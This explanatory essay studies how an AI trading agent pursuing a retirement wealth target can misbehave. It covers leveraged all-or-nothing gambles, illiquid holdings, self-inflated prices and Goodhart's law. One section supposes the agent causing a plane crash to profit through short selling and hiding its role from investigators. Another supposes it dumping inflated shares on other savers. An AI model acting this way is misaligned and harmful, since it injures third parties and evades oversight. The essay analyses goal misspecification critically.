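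A borrowing limit also protects the client less if she can lose borrowed money faster than the agent can sell. *With Leverage, the Gambler is Not the One Who Gets Ruined* (Kuszmaul, 2026) analyses a gambler with no deadline who makes only fair bets but can risk L times what she has. Without leverage, her chance of multiplying her money by r is at most 1/r, and with leverage it rises to nearly r^(−1/L). Her best method is to make a long series of bets, each for a tiny gain at a tiny risk of losing everything, including the loan. Every gain lets her borrow more for the next bet.

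If H could risk five times her wealth in this way, she would double her money 87% of the time, even if the agent had no skill. But the bets are fair, so her average result can't be better than the $500,000 she started with. In the other 13% of cases, she would therefore owe an average of about $2.9 million, and the lender would lose whatever she couldn't pay.

Kuszmaul compares this with Lehman Brothers, the investment bank that collapsed in 2008. Lehman multiplied its shareholders' equity about eightfold between 1995 and 2008, while holding assets worth at least 20 times its equity. In his model, a company making fair bets with that much leverage would achieve the same growth about 90% of the time. He warns that this is a toy model and that some of Lehman's growth came from raising new capital. Still, a long run of success is weak evidence that a heavily leveraged agent invests well, and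 the designers relied on FAI's record when they let it trade unsupervised.

A rule against borrowing also fails if the agent may buy options. For $500,000, a bank could sell H the same contract that pays $1 million or nothing, and no loan would appear on her account. Krabichler and Wunsch mention such a contract and its main danger, that the seller might go bankrupt before paying. They add that an investor can come close to this payoff by combining ordinary options from several sellers. An agent that can't borrow but can trade options could therefore set up the gamble on its first day, and H would still have about one chance in seven of retiring with nothing.

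## Does counting the size of the shortfall repair the goal?

Counting the size of the shortfall does not repair the goal if the agent minimises the average shortfall. In the market described above, that goal leads to exactly the same gamble as maximising the chance of reaching $1 million. The agent stops gambling only if the penalty grows faster than the shortfall, or if a constraint outside the goal, such as a ban on borrowing, prevents it.

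Human financial planners have their own version of this problem, because they too judge retirement plans by a threshold.

### The probability of success

Planners commonly test a plan with a Monte Carlo simulation. Software generates perhaps 1,000 possible futures by drawing random investment returns for each year, subtracts the client's spending from her savings, and counts the futures in which she can pay for everything she planned. If she wants $50,000 a year for 30 years and gets it in 487 of 1,000 futures, the plan's "probability of success" is 48.7%. The planner chooses an acceptable probability, such as 90%, and looks for a plan that reaches it.

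The example comes from David Blanchett, a retirement researcher at the asset manager PGIM. In CFA Institute's *Rethinking Retirement Planning Outcome Metrics* (2023), he criticises the score for counting all failures the same, whether the money runs out in the 10th year or the 30th, and whether the retiree falls short by $1 or $1 million. Sondergeld (2026), in *Life's Persistent Questions #7*, compares this with insurance, where a dented bumper and a wrecked car are both accidents but nobody would price them alike. A retiree whose state pension covers her essential bills can run out of savings and still get by.

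A score that jumps at a threshold can also change greatly for minor reasons. Krabichler and Wunsch simulated a portfolio that followed the all-or-nothing policy but traded only once a week. It reached its goal 47% of the time when trading was free and 1% of the time when each trade cost 0.5%. Yet the average share of the goal it achieved fell only from 92% to 88%, so the costs must have left many portfolios just short.

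Blanchett would rather measure goal completion, the percentage of the goal that the client can fund. In his example, the goal is $100 a year for ten years. Half the runs fall short, so the plan has a 50% chance of success, but on average it funds 90% of the goal. The runs that fall short must therefore fund about 80% of it on average.

*Redefining the Optimal Retirement Income Strategy* (Blanchett, 2022) gives a fuller version. A couple aged 65 want $80,000 a year, including $56,000 for essentials. They have $1 million in savings and will receive $40,000 a year from Social Security, the US state pension. Their plan has a 70.2% probability of success and a goal completion score of 98.2%. Even in the simulation's fifth percentile, they can cover their essentials until the final year, when they have 75% of what they need.

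Part of the gap between 70% and 98% comes from the completion score's more forgiving model of how people live. In the success rate calculation, the couple never change their spending, while in the completion score they can cut back on luxuries when markets do badly. The completion score also weights lost essentials more heavily than lost luxuries and gives some credit for spending above the goal. Blanchett discloses that PGIM is developing products based on the research. But he is right that the success rate doesn't measure the size of a failure.

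### Do the scores make retirees spend too little?

Many retirees do seem to spend less than they could. According to InvestmentNews' *Why retirees underspend, and what advisors can do about it*, Blanchett and the economist Michael Finke found that retirees spend about 80% of their lifetime income, such as pensions, but only about half of what they get from wages and capital. Reddi's *Why Retirees Underspend and What it Means for Advisors* cites research by the Employee Benefit Research Institute, which found that people who retired with $200,000 to $500,000 used up 27% of that money in their first 18 years of retirement, and that about a third of all the retirees in the sample had more than they started with.

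It is much less clear that success scores are to blame. These studies measure what retirees spend, not what they would have spent if an adviser had given them a different number. People may hold money back for medical bills or for their children. Medical bills can't be the only reason, since one Canadian study found that couples over 85 save or give away about a quarter of their income despite public health care. Simonoff (2025), in *The Monte Carlo Merry-Go-Round*, calls the evidence on underspending itself inconclusive and suggests that the cautious return forecasts in advisers' simulations may be part of the problem.

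A plan that has to survive 90% of simulated futures will leave money unspent in most of them. Finke and the planner Michael Kitces argue in ThinkAdvisor's *To Change Your Clients' View of Retirement, Stop Using This Phrase* (2025) that the same plan can feel very different to clients depending on how an adviser frames the result. Blanchett calculates that, at a completion score of 95%, a household with a small pension and mostly essential spending can withdraw 3.8% of its savings in the first year, while one with a large pension and flexible spending can withdraw 5.2%. A planner who looks only at the probability that the portfolio lasts would give both households the same advice. Blanchett suggests that advisers who keep using success rates should aim for about 80%.

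### Why average shortfall leads to the same gamble

For H, who has a single goal of $1 million, the plain version of goal completion is easy to calculate. If she ends with $800,000, she has completed 80% of the goal and her shortfall is $200,000. An agent that maximises average completion is therefore minimising her average shortfall. Her strategies compare as follows:

| Strategy | Average shortfall | Average share of goal funded |
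|---|---|---|
| Safe account | $389,000 | 61% |
| Steady 60% stock, 40% safe | $254,000 | 75% |
| All stock | $238,000 | 76% |
| Browne's all-or-nothing policy | $142,000 | 86% |

The policy that ruins her one time in seven again ranks first. Krabichler and Wunsch prove that no other policy can beat it on this measure, provided that the goal is a fixed sum and the investor can't already reach it safely, has unlimited credit, and can produce any pattern of payoffs by trading.

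The agent divides H's $500,000 among possible outcomes. Money above $1 million still doesn't count, but below that, each extra dollar reduces the shortfall by one dollar. The agent is therefore maximising expected wealth again, except that it ignores anything over the goal.

As before, a dollar of payoff costs least, relative to its probability, in the outcomes where the stock ends highest, so the agent buys payoffs in those outcomes first. It has no reason to stop at half a million and save some money for the bad outcomes, because every dollar up to the goal counts equally. It therefore secures the full $1 million in each outcome before moving to the next, just as an agent maximising the probability of success does.

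Making the penalty grow more slowly than the shortfall, for instance as its square root, doesn't help either. Krabichler and Wunsch show that the policy is the same for every penalty of the form shortfall^p with p between 0 and 1.

### A penalty that grows faster

Suppose the agent minimises the average of the squared shortfall instead. Missing by $400,000 then counts as four times as bad as missing by $200,000, so an extra dollar does more good in an outcome where H is poor than where she is nearly comfortable. This gives the agent a reason to spread her money across the possible outcomes.

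For any p above 1, the best policy leaves H with this shortfall in each outcome:

shortfall = the smaller of $1 million and a · ρ^(1/(p − 1))

Here ρ measures how expensive a dollar is in that outcome relative to its probability, and a is a constant that makes the whole plan cost $500,000. The agent accepts larger shortfalls where dollars are expensive. When p is only slightly above 1, the exponent is enormous, and small differences in price separate outcomes that the agent funds almost fully from outcomes that it abandons. As p rises, the exponent shrinks and H's wealth varies less. In her market, the formula gives:

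| Penalty | Stock at the start | Median final wealth | One outcome in twenty is at or below | Chance of ending with nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortfall (p = 1) | $620,000 | $1 million | $0 | 14% |
| p = 1.5 | $532,000 | $932,000 | $84,000 | 4.5% |
| Squared (p = 2) | $409,000 | $834,000 | $391,000 | 1.2% |
| Cubed (p = 3) | $246,000 | $736,000 | $494,000 | 0.04% |

The squared penalty produces a strategy that looks like something a sensible adviser might recommend. H starts with about 80% of her savings in stock and has a 92% chance of ending with more than the $500,000 she started with. But the agent never quite gets her to $1 million, so a planner who scored the strategy by its probability of reaching that goal would give it zero. She always falls short because the penalty for the last few dollars of shortfall is so small that the money does more good in outcomes where the shortfall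 is larger.

The designers still have to choose p, and the table shows how much that choice matters. They can't determine from facts about markets whether H would prefer the squared or the cubed penalty.

The designers could also set a floor. Krabichler and Wunsch describe a policy that puts enough in safe bonds to guarantee part of the goal and takes risks with the rest. If the designers guaranteed H $400,000, the agent would reach $1 million about 66% of the time and leave her with $400,000 otherwise. This removes the worst outcome, but the agent still bets everything above the floor, and someone has to know how much money H can't do without.

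Blanchett's full score is more elaborate than average completion but has a related weakness. He acknowledges that it would generally push households heading towards ruin into riskier portfolios, which "may not be practical".

### When linear shortfall works well

*Risk Measures for DC Pension Plan Decumulation* (Forsyth and Li, 2025) recommends a penalty proportional to the shortfall ("linear shortfall") for people drawing down their savings. Taken on its own, this seems to contradict the result above.

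Forsyth and Li model a 65-year-old retiree with $1 million. Each year for 30 years she withdraws between $30,000 and $60,000, adjusted for inflation, and divides the rest between a stock index and short-term US government debt. She can't borrow to invest. If her savings run out, she keeps withdrawing the minimum and builds up debt, which they assume she covers by borrowing up to $200,000 against her home. The strategy maximises her total expected withdrawals minus a penalty for finishing below zero. Forsyth and Li compare penalising the probability of finishing below zero with penalising the average shortfall.

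They worked out the strategies in a model fitted to American returns from 1926 to 2023, then tested them on a million artificial histories made by shuffling blocks of the real data. With the penalties set so that average withdrawals were about $53,000 a year in both cases, the results were:

| What the strategy penalises | Chance of ending in debt | Average debt when that happens | Average final wealth in the worst 5% of outcomes |
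|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of shortfall | 1.2% | about $309,000 | −$74,000 |
| Linear shortfall | 2.3% | about $68,000 | −$31,000 |

The retiree fails about twice as often under linear shortfall, but her home would cover the average shortfall when she fails, which it would not do under the other penalty. Forsyth and Li also tested the popular rule of withdrawing 4% of the initial savings every year, adjusted for inflation, from a portfolio split equally between stocks and bonds. It failed more than 10% of the time, although the comparison is a little unfair because the rule never lets her cut her spending to $30,000.

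These findings are compatible with Krabichler and Wunsch's theorem because the retiree is in a very different position from H. The ban on leverage stops her from concentrating her money on the outcomes where stocks do best, and she can spend less after bad returns. She also starts out nearly safe, because she has $1 million, her minimum withdrawals add up to $900,000, and short-term government debt has roughly kept pace with inflation. She takes risks to spend more, whereas H has to take risks to have any chance of meeting her goal.

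Even so, the strategy goes to extremes where the rules allow it. Forsyth and Li found that the best withdrawal is nearly always either $30,000 or $60,000. This is probably the same effect as before, since every dollar withdrawn counts equally.

Limits on what an agent can do may matter as much as the wording of its goal. Krabichler and Wunsch trained a neural network to minimise its average shortfall from a target of 100, starting with 70. In theory, the best policy reaches the target 93% of the time and otherwise loses everything. The network reached it 41% of the time, but its fifth-percentile result was 49 instead of zero. It could not have carried out the full gamble, because it traded weekly, its design let it hold at most one share, initially worth 100, and its training also lightly penalised overshooting.

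Linear shortfall could be a reasonable goal for H if the designers measured it from a level she could already reach safely and stopped the agent from borrowing. It is as dangerous as the threshold it was meant to replace if it is measured from $1 million and the agent has unlimited credit.

### A target is a utility function in disguise

Bordley and LiCalzi (2000), in *Decision analysis using targets instead of utility functions*, give a more general way to see which goals are safe. They prove that maximising the chance of beating a random target is the same as maximising expected utility. If T is the target and x is H's final wealth, the matching utility function is:

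U(x) = the probability that T is no higher than x

A utility function that rises from 0 for the worst outcome to 1 for the best has the same mathematical form as a table of cumulative probabilities, so either can be read as the other. A fixed target of $1 million corresponds to a step function, with a utility of 0 for every sum below $1 million and 1 for every sum at or above it. This function suits Bernoulli's prisoner but not H, who would be glad to have $900,000.

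The penalties above are also equivalent to random targets. If the agent must beat a number equally likely to fall anywhere between zero and $1 million, each extra dollar in that range raises its chance of success by the same amount. This goal is equivalent to the linear penalty, so the agent gambles. If it must beat only the lower of two such numbers, low targets are more likely than high ones, so the first dollars raise its chance the most, as they do under the equivalent squared penalty. The policy in the squared row of the table beats this target 92% of the time, compared with 86% for the all-or-nothing policy.

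Making the target random is therefore not enough to solve the problem. If the designers drew the target from a bell curve centred on $1 million, each extra dollar would raise H's chance of meeting it by more than the last until her savings reached $1 million. Below that amount, the agent would still be inclined to gamble. Abbas, Matheson and Bordley (2009), in *Effective utility functions induced by organizational target-based incentives*, find that many corporate incentive schemes produce S-shaped utilities of this kind.

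The target must also be independent of the investment results. Bordley and LiCalzi give the example of inflation, which makes the same return worth less and so raises the return an investor needs. In that case, measuring both the target and the return in purchasing power can restore independence.

### When is it safe to delegate a target?

H faces the same problem as a company that tells a manager to hit a number. Abbas and Matheson's *Utility-Probability Duality* proposes giving each option its own target. The principal sets the target so that the option's chance of beating it equals the option's expected utility to her. An agent who picks the option most likely to beat its own target then picks the one she would have wanted.

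In Abbas and Matheson's example, a project manager has a revenue target of $3 million and an 85% chance of meeting it. He then finds a better project that is almost certain to bring in $3 million. If the target stayed the same, he might not try for much more. Keeping the company's attitude to risk constant, Abbas and Matheson raise the target to $4.1 million, which he has a 95% chance of meeting. Both he and the company are better off. The method assumes that the manager and the company agree on the probabilities.

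A principal who must set one target before she knows the options will sometimes lose by it. *Optimizing Fixed Targets in Organizations Through Simulation* (Hupman and Abbas, 2014) simulated managers choosing among projects whose average payoffs ranged from 0 to 1. With a target of zero, a company indifferent to risk lost about 0.05 on average when the manager had two projects to choose from, and more than 0.25 when he had twenty. The best target rose with the number of projects and fell as the company became more averse to risk. A target that suits an agent with a few strategies may therefore be a poor one for an agent with many, and Nay's designers gave FAI 2.0 a wider range of strategies at the same time as its new goal.

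People respond to targets roughly as the theory predicts. In four experiments with lotteries, Zellner and Abbas (2023, *Experimental Assessment of Utility Functions Induced by Fixed and Uncertain Targets*) confirmed the predicted utilities, though people chose less consistently as the number of possible targets grew.

H could safely delegate a fixed target if falling just short of that sum really would be much worse for her than reaching it, or if she could recalculate the target for every strategy the agent might use. To recalculate it, she would have to write down her utility function, and she might as well give that to the agent instead. The function would still cover only her money, and *On Equivalent Target-Oriented Formulations for Multiattribute Utility* shows that the match between targets and utilities can fail when a person cares about several things at once.

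## Why can a client be rich on paper and still unable to retire?

The total on a client's statement is the value of her holdings at their latest prices. To retire, she needs money she can spend every year, and enough of it to cover her expenses at that year's prices. An agent pursuing any of the goals discussed so far, from expected wealth to squared shortfall, treats the total as if it were that money. It can therefore reach $1 million without gambling and still leave her unable to retire.

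### Selling 400,000 shares

Suppose FAI 2.0 has put H's savings into one small company. She owns 400,000 shares, the last trade was at $5, and her statement shows $2 million. But only about 2,000 of the company's shares trade on an ordinary day. If the agent sells a tenth of that volume, 200 shares a day, selling everything will take 2,000 trading days, or about eight years.

Selling 200 shares a day at $5 brings in $1,000 a day, or about $250,000 a year, which is more than most people retire on. But the company has to survive for eight years, and the price has to stay at $5 while a single seller supplies a tenth of all the shares traded. H also can't raise money quickly. If she needs $60,000 for an operation next week, the agent must sell 12,000 shares, which is more than normally trade in a week.

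Caccioli, Bouchaud and Farmer (2012), in *A proposal for impact-adjusted valuation*, point out that quoted prices are only marginal prices, which give the value of selling a tiny number of shares. A bigger sale pushes the price down as it proceeds. For a sale at a reasonable pace, they estimate the fall by the time the last share goes as:

fall in price = Y · σ · √(Q / V)

Q is the number of shares sold, V is the number that trade in a day, σ is the share's daily volatility, and Y is a constant close to 1. Because of the square root, a sale four times as large moves the price only about twice as far.

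The evidence for the square root is unusually good. Sato and Kanazawa (2024), in *Does the square-root price impact law belong to the strict universal scalings?*, used records of every trading account on the Tokyo Stock Exchange over nearly eight years. They split the records into two periods and measured the exponent for each heavily traded stock in each period, which gave 2,299 measurements. The average was 0.489, compared with 0.5 for an exact square root, and their simulations suggest that the small gap and most of the scatter come from limited data. *The "double" square-root law* (2025) also uses Tokyo data and presents evidence that the effect is mechanical, meaning that trading itself moves the price.

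H's company trades far less than the stocks in the Tokyo study, so the formula gives only a rough estimate here. Suppose her shares typically move 3% a day and Y is 1. Selling 20,000 of them, at 200 a day, takes 100 trading days and lowers the price by about 9.5%, to $4.53. Her average discount over the whole sale is two thirds of that 9.5%, so she gets about $94,000 for shares that her statement valued at $100,000.

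She has 380,000 left. The formula can't simply be extended to them, because Caccioli and colleagues trust it only for price falls of up to about 20%. How much she gets for the rest depends on whether the price recovers after each block of sales, and researchers disagree about how much of the effect is permanent. If the price recovered fully each time, she would receive about $1.87 million for all twenty blocks. If it never recovered, the price would end at about 68 cents and she would receive roughly $850,000. Selling much faster would probably be worse than either, since buyers may withdraw and the price may then fall much further than the formula predicts.

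Thin trading therefore delays H's sale and could lose her more than half her money, but it doesn't quite lead to the outcome in Nay's story, in which selling reduces her wealth to almost nothing. Nay says such cases are "not uncommon" and gives the example of the richest Americans, whose wealth is mostly in one company and would shrink if they sold large amounts. His example doesn't quite match H's case, because a billionaire can live on a small fraction of the holding, whereas H needs most of hers.

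If she borrowed to buy her shares, selling them could leave her with nothing. Suppose she holds $9 of shares for every $1 of her own money and has borrowed the rest. Her own money is then about 11% of the position. If selling everything pushes the price down by 17%, she sells at an average discount of about 11%, which wipes her out. In Caccioli and colleagues' model, the sale bankrupts the owner when her leverage (here 9) multiplied by the final fall in price exceeds 1.5. Selling a little to reduce the debt makes her position look worse at first, because the lower price applies immediately to all the shares she still holds. Caccioli and colleagues don't consider this a serious problem for heavily traded stocks, but they find that it can happen at surprisingly low leverage with credit default swaps, which insure against a borrower's default.

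### When the agent's own buying sets the price

H could also end up with very little if the agent's own purchases raised the price to $5. Suppose she owns 380,000 shares at $4.57, and the agent buys 20,000 more over 100 trading days. By the same formula, the purchases lift the price to $5. The agent spends about $97,000, and the quoted value of H's shares rises by about $265,000. She seems to be $168,000 richer, although nothing about the company has changed. The more shares she already owns, the larger this apparent profit is, so an agent whose reward depends on the statement has a growing reason to keep buying. When the agent stops, the shares lose the demand that was raising their price.

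Something similar happens to real funds. Van der Beck, Bouchaud and Villamaina (2025), in *Self-Inflated Funds*, studied American exchange-traded funds, which investors buy and sell like shares. They estimate that when a fund buys 1% of a stock's daily trading volume, the price rises by 0.05% to 0.1%. The effect of one purchase is tiny, but the effects can build up. When a fund that holds thinly traded stocks takes in new money, it buys more of them, which pushes up their prices and the fund's returns, and the higher returns attract more money. Investors chased the returns created by a fund's own buying as well as returns from other sources.

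Stocks in which such inflated funds owned more than 5% returned as little as −30% over the following three years. Van der Beck and colleagues cite the collapse of the investment firm Archegos as a prominent case of a fund whose own trading drove its returns. They stress that they are not accusing concentrated funds of pushing up prices on purpose. The funds grew without moving into stocks that are easier to trade. Buying more of what it already held would likewise raise FAI 2.0's score, even if it didn't intend to manipulate prices.

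Caccioli and colleagues propose valuing a holding at what selling all of it would probably bring, which removes what they call the "illusion of profit". Scoring the agent this way would be a clear improvement, because the agent would gain nothing by pushing up a price that its own sale would push down again. But someone would still have to choose a value between $850,000 and $1.87 million for H's 400,000 shares, because the formula doesn't determine it.

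### Values that come from an appraiser

Some assets have no market quote. Private equity funds own companies whose shares don't trade on an exchange, so somebody has to estimate what the companies are worth. With few sales to go on, an appraiser has good reason to rely on the previous estimate, and the reported values then lag behind the real ones.

Suppose each quarter's appraisal gives 60% weight to the last appraisal and 40% to the asset's current worth. H has $1 million in the fund, and its true value suddenly falls by 30% to $700,000 and stays there. Her next four quarterly statements show $880,000, $808,000, $765,000 and $739,000. If true quarterly returns are unrelated to one another, this much smoothing also halves the reported volatility.

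An agent that relied on the reports would buy far too much of the fund. FAI learned to seek high returns for the risk taken, and the fund would appear to offer the same return at half the risk. The Kelly share is inversely proportional to the square of volatility, so reporting half the true volatility quadruples it. The 40% weight is an assumption, and real appraisals may lag by more or less.

Private assets may soon be common in American 401(k) plans, workplace plans in which employees invest their retirement savings in options their employer provides. Federal law has never banned them from these plans, but many employers have avoided them, partly for fear of lawsuits. Official advice has changed with the administration. In 2020 the Department of Labor wrote that employers could offer a professionally managed fund that included some private equity. In December 2021 it warned typical plans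 against doing so, and in August 2025 it withdrew the warning.

In March 2026 the Department of Labor's *Fiduciary Duties in Selecting Designated Investment Alternatives* (2026) proposed a legal safe harbour under which courts would presume that an employer had chosen prudently if it had properly considered six factors, including liquidity and valuation. According to Bloomberg Government's *DOL Floats 401(k) Rule to Allow More Private Equity in Plans* (2026), the change could open a market worth nearly $14 trillion.

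The Congressional Research Service (2026), in *Department of Labor's Proposed Regulation on Fiduciary Duties in Selecting Designated Investment Alternatives*, explains that the proposal would not require employers to choose only fully liquid products, because these plans are for long-term saving. Employers would need an independent valuation of unlisted securities at least once a quarter. The argument about liquidity is reasonable for a worker of 30, who won't touch the money for decades and may earn more by locking it up, but it is much weaker for someone who retires next year. An independent appraiser has less reason than a fund's own manager to overstate values, but may be just as slow to change them.

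The White House received the final version of the rule for review on 5 November 2026. *The Labor Department's Final Rule on Private Assets in 401(k) Plans*, from the trade site HedgeCo.Net (2026), reported this four days later, when the text was not yet public, and the department does not appear to have released it since. *401(k) Plan Investments*, a report released on 10 November by GAO, Congress's auditors, found no consensus among researchers on whether private equity outperforms listed shares, or even on how to compare them. It also found that little is known about how much private equity 401(k) plans already hold.

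The courts may also make it easier to offer private assets in retirement plans. Former Intel employees sued over retirement funds that included hedge funds and private equity, and the Supreme Court agreed in January 2026 to hear the case. Law360's *Justices Seem To Support End To Intel 401(k) Fund Suit* later reported that the justices seemed likely to side with Intel.

### How much income $1 million buys

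Suppose H's million is entirely in cash. Whether she can retire on it still depends on interest rates. Merton (2014) argues in *The Crisis in Retirement Planning* that savers want to know whether they will have enough income to live comfortably, but their plans report the size of the pot, its returns and how much it fluctuates. He thinks this focus leads managers to hold the wrong assets.

If H spends the same amount each year, adjusted for inflation, and uses up a sum S over n years, her yearly income is:

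income = S · r / (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

Here r is the real interest rate, meaning the rate after inflation. For $1 million, this gives:

| Real interest rate | Yearly income for 25 years | Yearly income for 35 years |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | $64,000 | $54,000 |
| 2% | $51,000 | $40,000 |
| 0.5% | $43,000 | $31,000 |

Over 25 years, the fall from 4% to 0.5% cuts her income by a third, a large loss for someone who has just stopped working. Merton gives a more dramatic example, in which a retiree with $1 million gets $40,000 to $50,000 a year when an inflation-protected annuity returns 4% to 5%, but only $5,000 when it returns 0.5%. That example greatly overstates the loss because it counts only interest. An annuity pays an income for life in exchange for a lump sum, and its payments normally return the capital as well.

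At a real rate of 0.5%, H would need about $1.5 million to get the $64,000 a year that $1 million buys at 4%. The comfortable minimum should depend on interest rates on the day she retires, but the designers fixed it years in advance.

This changes which assets are safe. US Treasury bills, a form of short-term government debt, hardly ever lose value, but the retirement income they can buy rises and falls with interest rates. Merton calculates that Treasury bills were nearly as volatile as the stock market when measured by that income. For a 45-year-old planning to retire at 65, the safe asset is an inflation-protected annuity that starts paying in twenty years. Its market value varied over a 30% range during 2012, but the income it promised did not change.

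Once H has enough to reach $1 million safely, an agent aiming for that sum would move everything into the safe account, which is much like a Treasury bill. This would leave her retirement income exposed to changes in interest rates. The agent would avoid long-term inflation-protected bonds, which would secure her income, because their price might be below the target on the day she retires. Merton makes the same complaint about regulators, arguing that a rule guaranteeing a minimum account value, though meant to protect savers, would stop managers from holding the assets that are safest for retirement income.

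Inflation can do as much harm as low interest rates. If prices rise by 3% a year, $1 million in ten years will buy what $744,000 buys now. The safe account that turned H's $500,000 into $611,000 would leave her with about $454,000 in today's money, less than she started with, even though her balance never fell. If she reaches $1 million after ten years of 3% inflation and then retires at a real rate of 0.5%, she can spend about $32,000 a year in today's money for 25 years. With no inflation and a real rate of 4%, she could spend twice as much, but the agent scores both outcomes as complete successes.

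Merton's remedy is to set a target for real income, hold bonds that track the cost of that income, and take other risks only when they improve the chance of reaching it. The saver doesn't have to buy an annuity, but she should be able to afford one whatever has happened to interest rates and inflation. This corrects the unit of measurement from wealth to income, but the threshold is still a problem because Merton wants the manager to maximise the likelihood of reaching a set income. An agent with unlimited credit would gamble for $64,000 a year just as it gambled for $1 million, and Merton's advice works only because he assumes an ordinary fund manager.

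### Harm to other people

Even if the designers measured H's wealth perfectly, as secure real income she can spend whenever she likes, the agent could still earn it by causing a plane crash. In Nay's last case, the agent profits by short selling. Before the crash, it borrows and sells shares that the crash will hurt, then it buys them back later for less.

Let W be H's final wealth, and let U be any function that scores it. The agent picks the plan with the highest average U(W). Two plans that give H the same chances of the same sums get the same score, whatever they do to anyone else. If the crash gives her better chances than patient investing, every U that rises with wealth ranks the crash higher. Expected wealth, the threshold, Bernoulli's logarithm and the squared shortfall all depend only on W, so none of them reflects what happens to the passengers. Making H more averse to risk doesn't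 help, because a crash that the agent has arranged may be a very safe bet.

The law affects W because investigators might trace the crash and seize the profits, but the agent would treat this as another investment risk. Suppose the crash is sure to bring H her $1 million unless investigators trace it, in which case she loses everything. Browne's policy reaches $1 million 86% of the time, so an agent maximising the chance of reaching that sum would prefer the crash whenever it estimated the risk of discovery at below 14%. A more capable agent could lower that risk by hiding its role better.

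Solving H's other problems can also cause harm, though less dramatically. Suppose the agent has driven up the price of a thinly traded share, and the designers now require that H be able to spend her wealth. The agent could meet this requirement by selling her shares to other savers before the price falls. H would retire comfortably, but the buyers would be left with wealth that existed only on paper.

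If the designers forbid such things, the agent will choose whichever plan scores best among those that nobody thought to forbid. It can consider derailments or factory fires if they ban plane crashes, and it can profit from a plane crash without short selling by buying options or shares in a rival airline.

A broader rule, such as "never profit from harm to others", covers more cases but is harder to apply. Most trades leave somebody worse off, even if it is only an investor who sold too early. The agent would have to decide, without guidance from the rule, which harms count and whether it caused them. Even a simple rule can leave room for disagreement. Nay cites an experiment in which 52 programmers each wrote software to enforce ordinary speed limits. Given the same driving data, their programs differed significantly in the number and type of citations they issued. A speed limit can also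 be too strict, for example when a driver who obeys it gets a passenger to hospital too late.

The designers could instead subtract a penalty for harm from the score. They would then need a way to measure every kind of harm and an exchange rate between dollars and lives. With any finite rate, a large enough profit would outweigh a death.

Restricting what the agent can do seems more promising, at least against the worst cases. If FAI can only place orders on an exchange, it can't bring down a plane. It could still run up the price of a small company's shares and sell them to other people's pension funds, using only orders it has permission to place.

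## Why does pursuing a proxy harder tend to make things worse?

People choose a proxy because it tracks what they want in the situations they know. An agent that pursues the proxy hard looks for the highest scores it can reach, and those are often in situations where the proxy no longer tracks the goal. Suppose FAI maximises expected wealth but a rule limits how much stock it may hold. As the designers loosen the limit, expected wealth keeps rising, but H's median wealth rises only until the limit reaches about 1.56 times her savings, then falls almost to nothing.

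Several researchers have tried to show that this pattern is general. Each result depends on assumptions, and H's case fits some of them better than others.

### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart wrote, in a paper on British monetary policy, that statistical patterns tend to break down when someone puts pressure on them "for control purposes". The popular version is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this can happen, and most of H's misfortunes fit one of them.

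In regressional Goodhart, an agent that picks the highest score selects partly for quality and partly for measurement error. Suppose FAI ranks funds by their past records, which vary as much through luck as through skill, with both following a bell curve. A fund whose record is 4 points above average is then, on average, only 2 points above average in skill. H gets less than the record suggests, but she still does better with a high-scoring fund than a low-scoring one. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this the easiest form to correct for, since anyone who knows how large the errors are can discount the scores. The slowly appraised private equity fund is another example, because if FAI ranks funds by reported return for reported risk, it will favour the ones whose appraisers are slowest to admit a loss.

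The size of the effect depends heavily on how the errors are distributed. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) find only a very weak effect when the errors follow a bell curve. They find a strong effect when extreme errors are much more common than extreme quality. In that case, higher scores among the top scorers go with lower quality. A fraudulent fund can report any return, so an agent that searches thousands of funds for the best record may well pick a fraudulent one.

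Extremal Goodhart occurs when the highest scores lie in unusual situations where the usual relationship between the proxy and the goal no longer holds. One cause is a simplified model that is accurate only near the data it was based on. The agent that maximises expected wealth is a clear example. With half of H's savings in stock, average growth is 2 percentage points a year higher and volatility takes only about 0.3 points off her median growth, so the average is a good guide to what she will probably get. With ten times her savings in stock, average growth is 40 points higher, but volatility takes 128 points off her median growth, because that loss grows with the square of the holding. Manheim and Garrabrant describe the same error in machine learning, where people leave out the higher powers in a formula because they are small in the observed range.

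The other cause is a change of regime, such as H's move from ordinary listed shares to a holding she can't easily sell. The threshold goal is probably extremal too. Among the ordinary portfolios compared earlier, those with a better chance of reaching $1 million also had higher medians and no real risk of ruin. Browne's policy had by far the best chance, but it ruined her one time in seven.

In causal Goodhart, pursuing a measure changes what it means. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a planner who uses wind speeds to site windmills and builds so many that they slow the wind. FAI does something similar when its own buying pushes up the price of H's shares. If FAI counts as a separate party with incentives of its own, rather than as its designers' tool, the same trades are an example of adversarial Goodhart. The usual illustration is a possibly untrue story from colonial India in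 which the British authorities paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the money.

Two of the failures fit none of the four types. H's $1 million may buy too little income because interest rates have fallen, but the agent did not lower them, and Manheim and Garrabrant's types cover only cases where optimisation causes the breakdown. The plane crash doesn't fit well either, because H's wealth was never a measure of the passengers' safety, which her instruction left out.

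### When the goal leaves something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) models goals that leave out some of what a person values. In the model, a person values several features of the world and always wants more of each. Resources are limited, so at some point more of one feature means less of another. Each feature has a minimum value. The person gives an agent a proxy that includes only some of the features, and the agent increases the proxy's value as far as it can.

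A case with two features shows what happens. The numbers come from Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, a philosophy paper that applies them to happiness and beauty. Here the features are quoted wealth and liquidity, meaning how easily H can sell what she owns. The agent has 20 units of resources to divide between them. For each feature, every doubling of the resources is worth one point to H:

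H's benefit = log₂(resources for wealth) + log₂(resources for liquidity)

The proxy counts only the first term. H starts with 8 units in each feature and 4 units unused:

| Resources for wealth | Resources for liquidity | Agent's score | H's benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 3.00 | 6.00 |
| 12 | 8 | 3.58 | 6.58 |
| 16 | 4 | 4.00 | 6.00 |
| 18 | 2 | 4.17 | 5.17 |
| 19 | 1 | 4.25 | 4.25 |
| 19 31/32 | 1/32 | 4.32 | −0.68 |

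The agent helps H at first, because it puts the unused resources to work. After that it can raise its score only by taking resources from liquidity. The best split for H is 10 and 10, which gives her 6.64, but the agent has no reason to stop near it, because giving up more liquidity increases wealth until liquidity reaches its floor. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove more generally that if the process converges, every feature the proxy leaves out ends at its floor.

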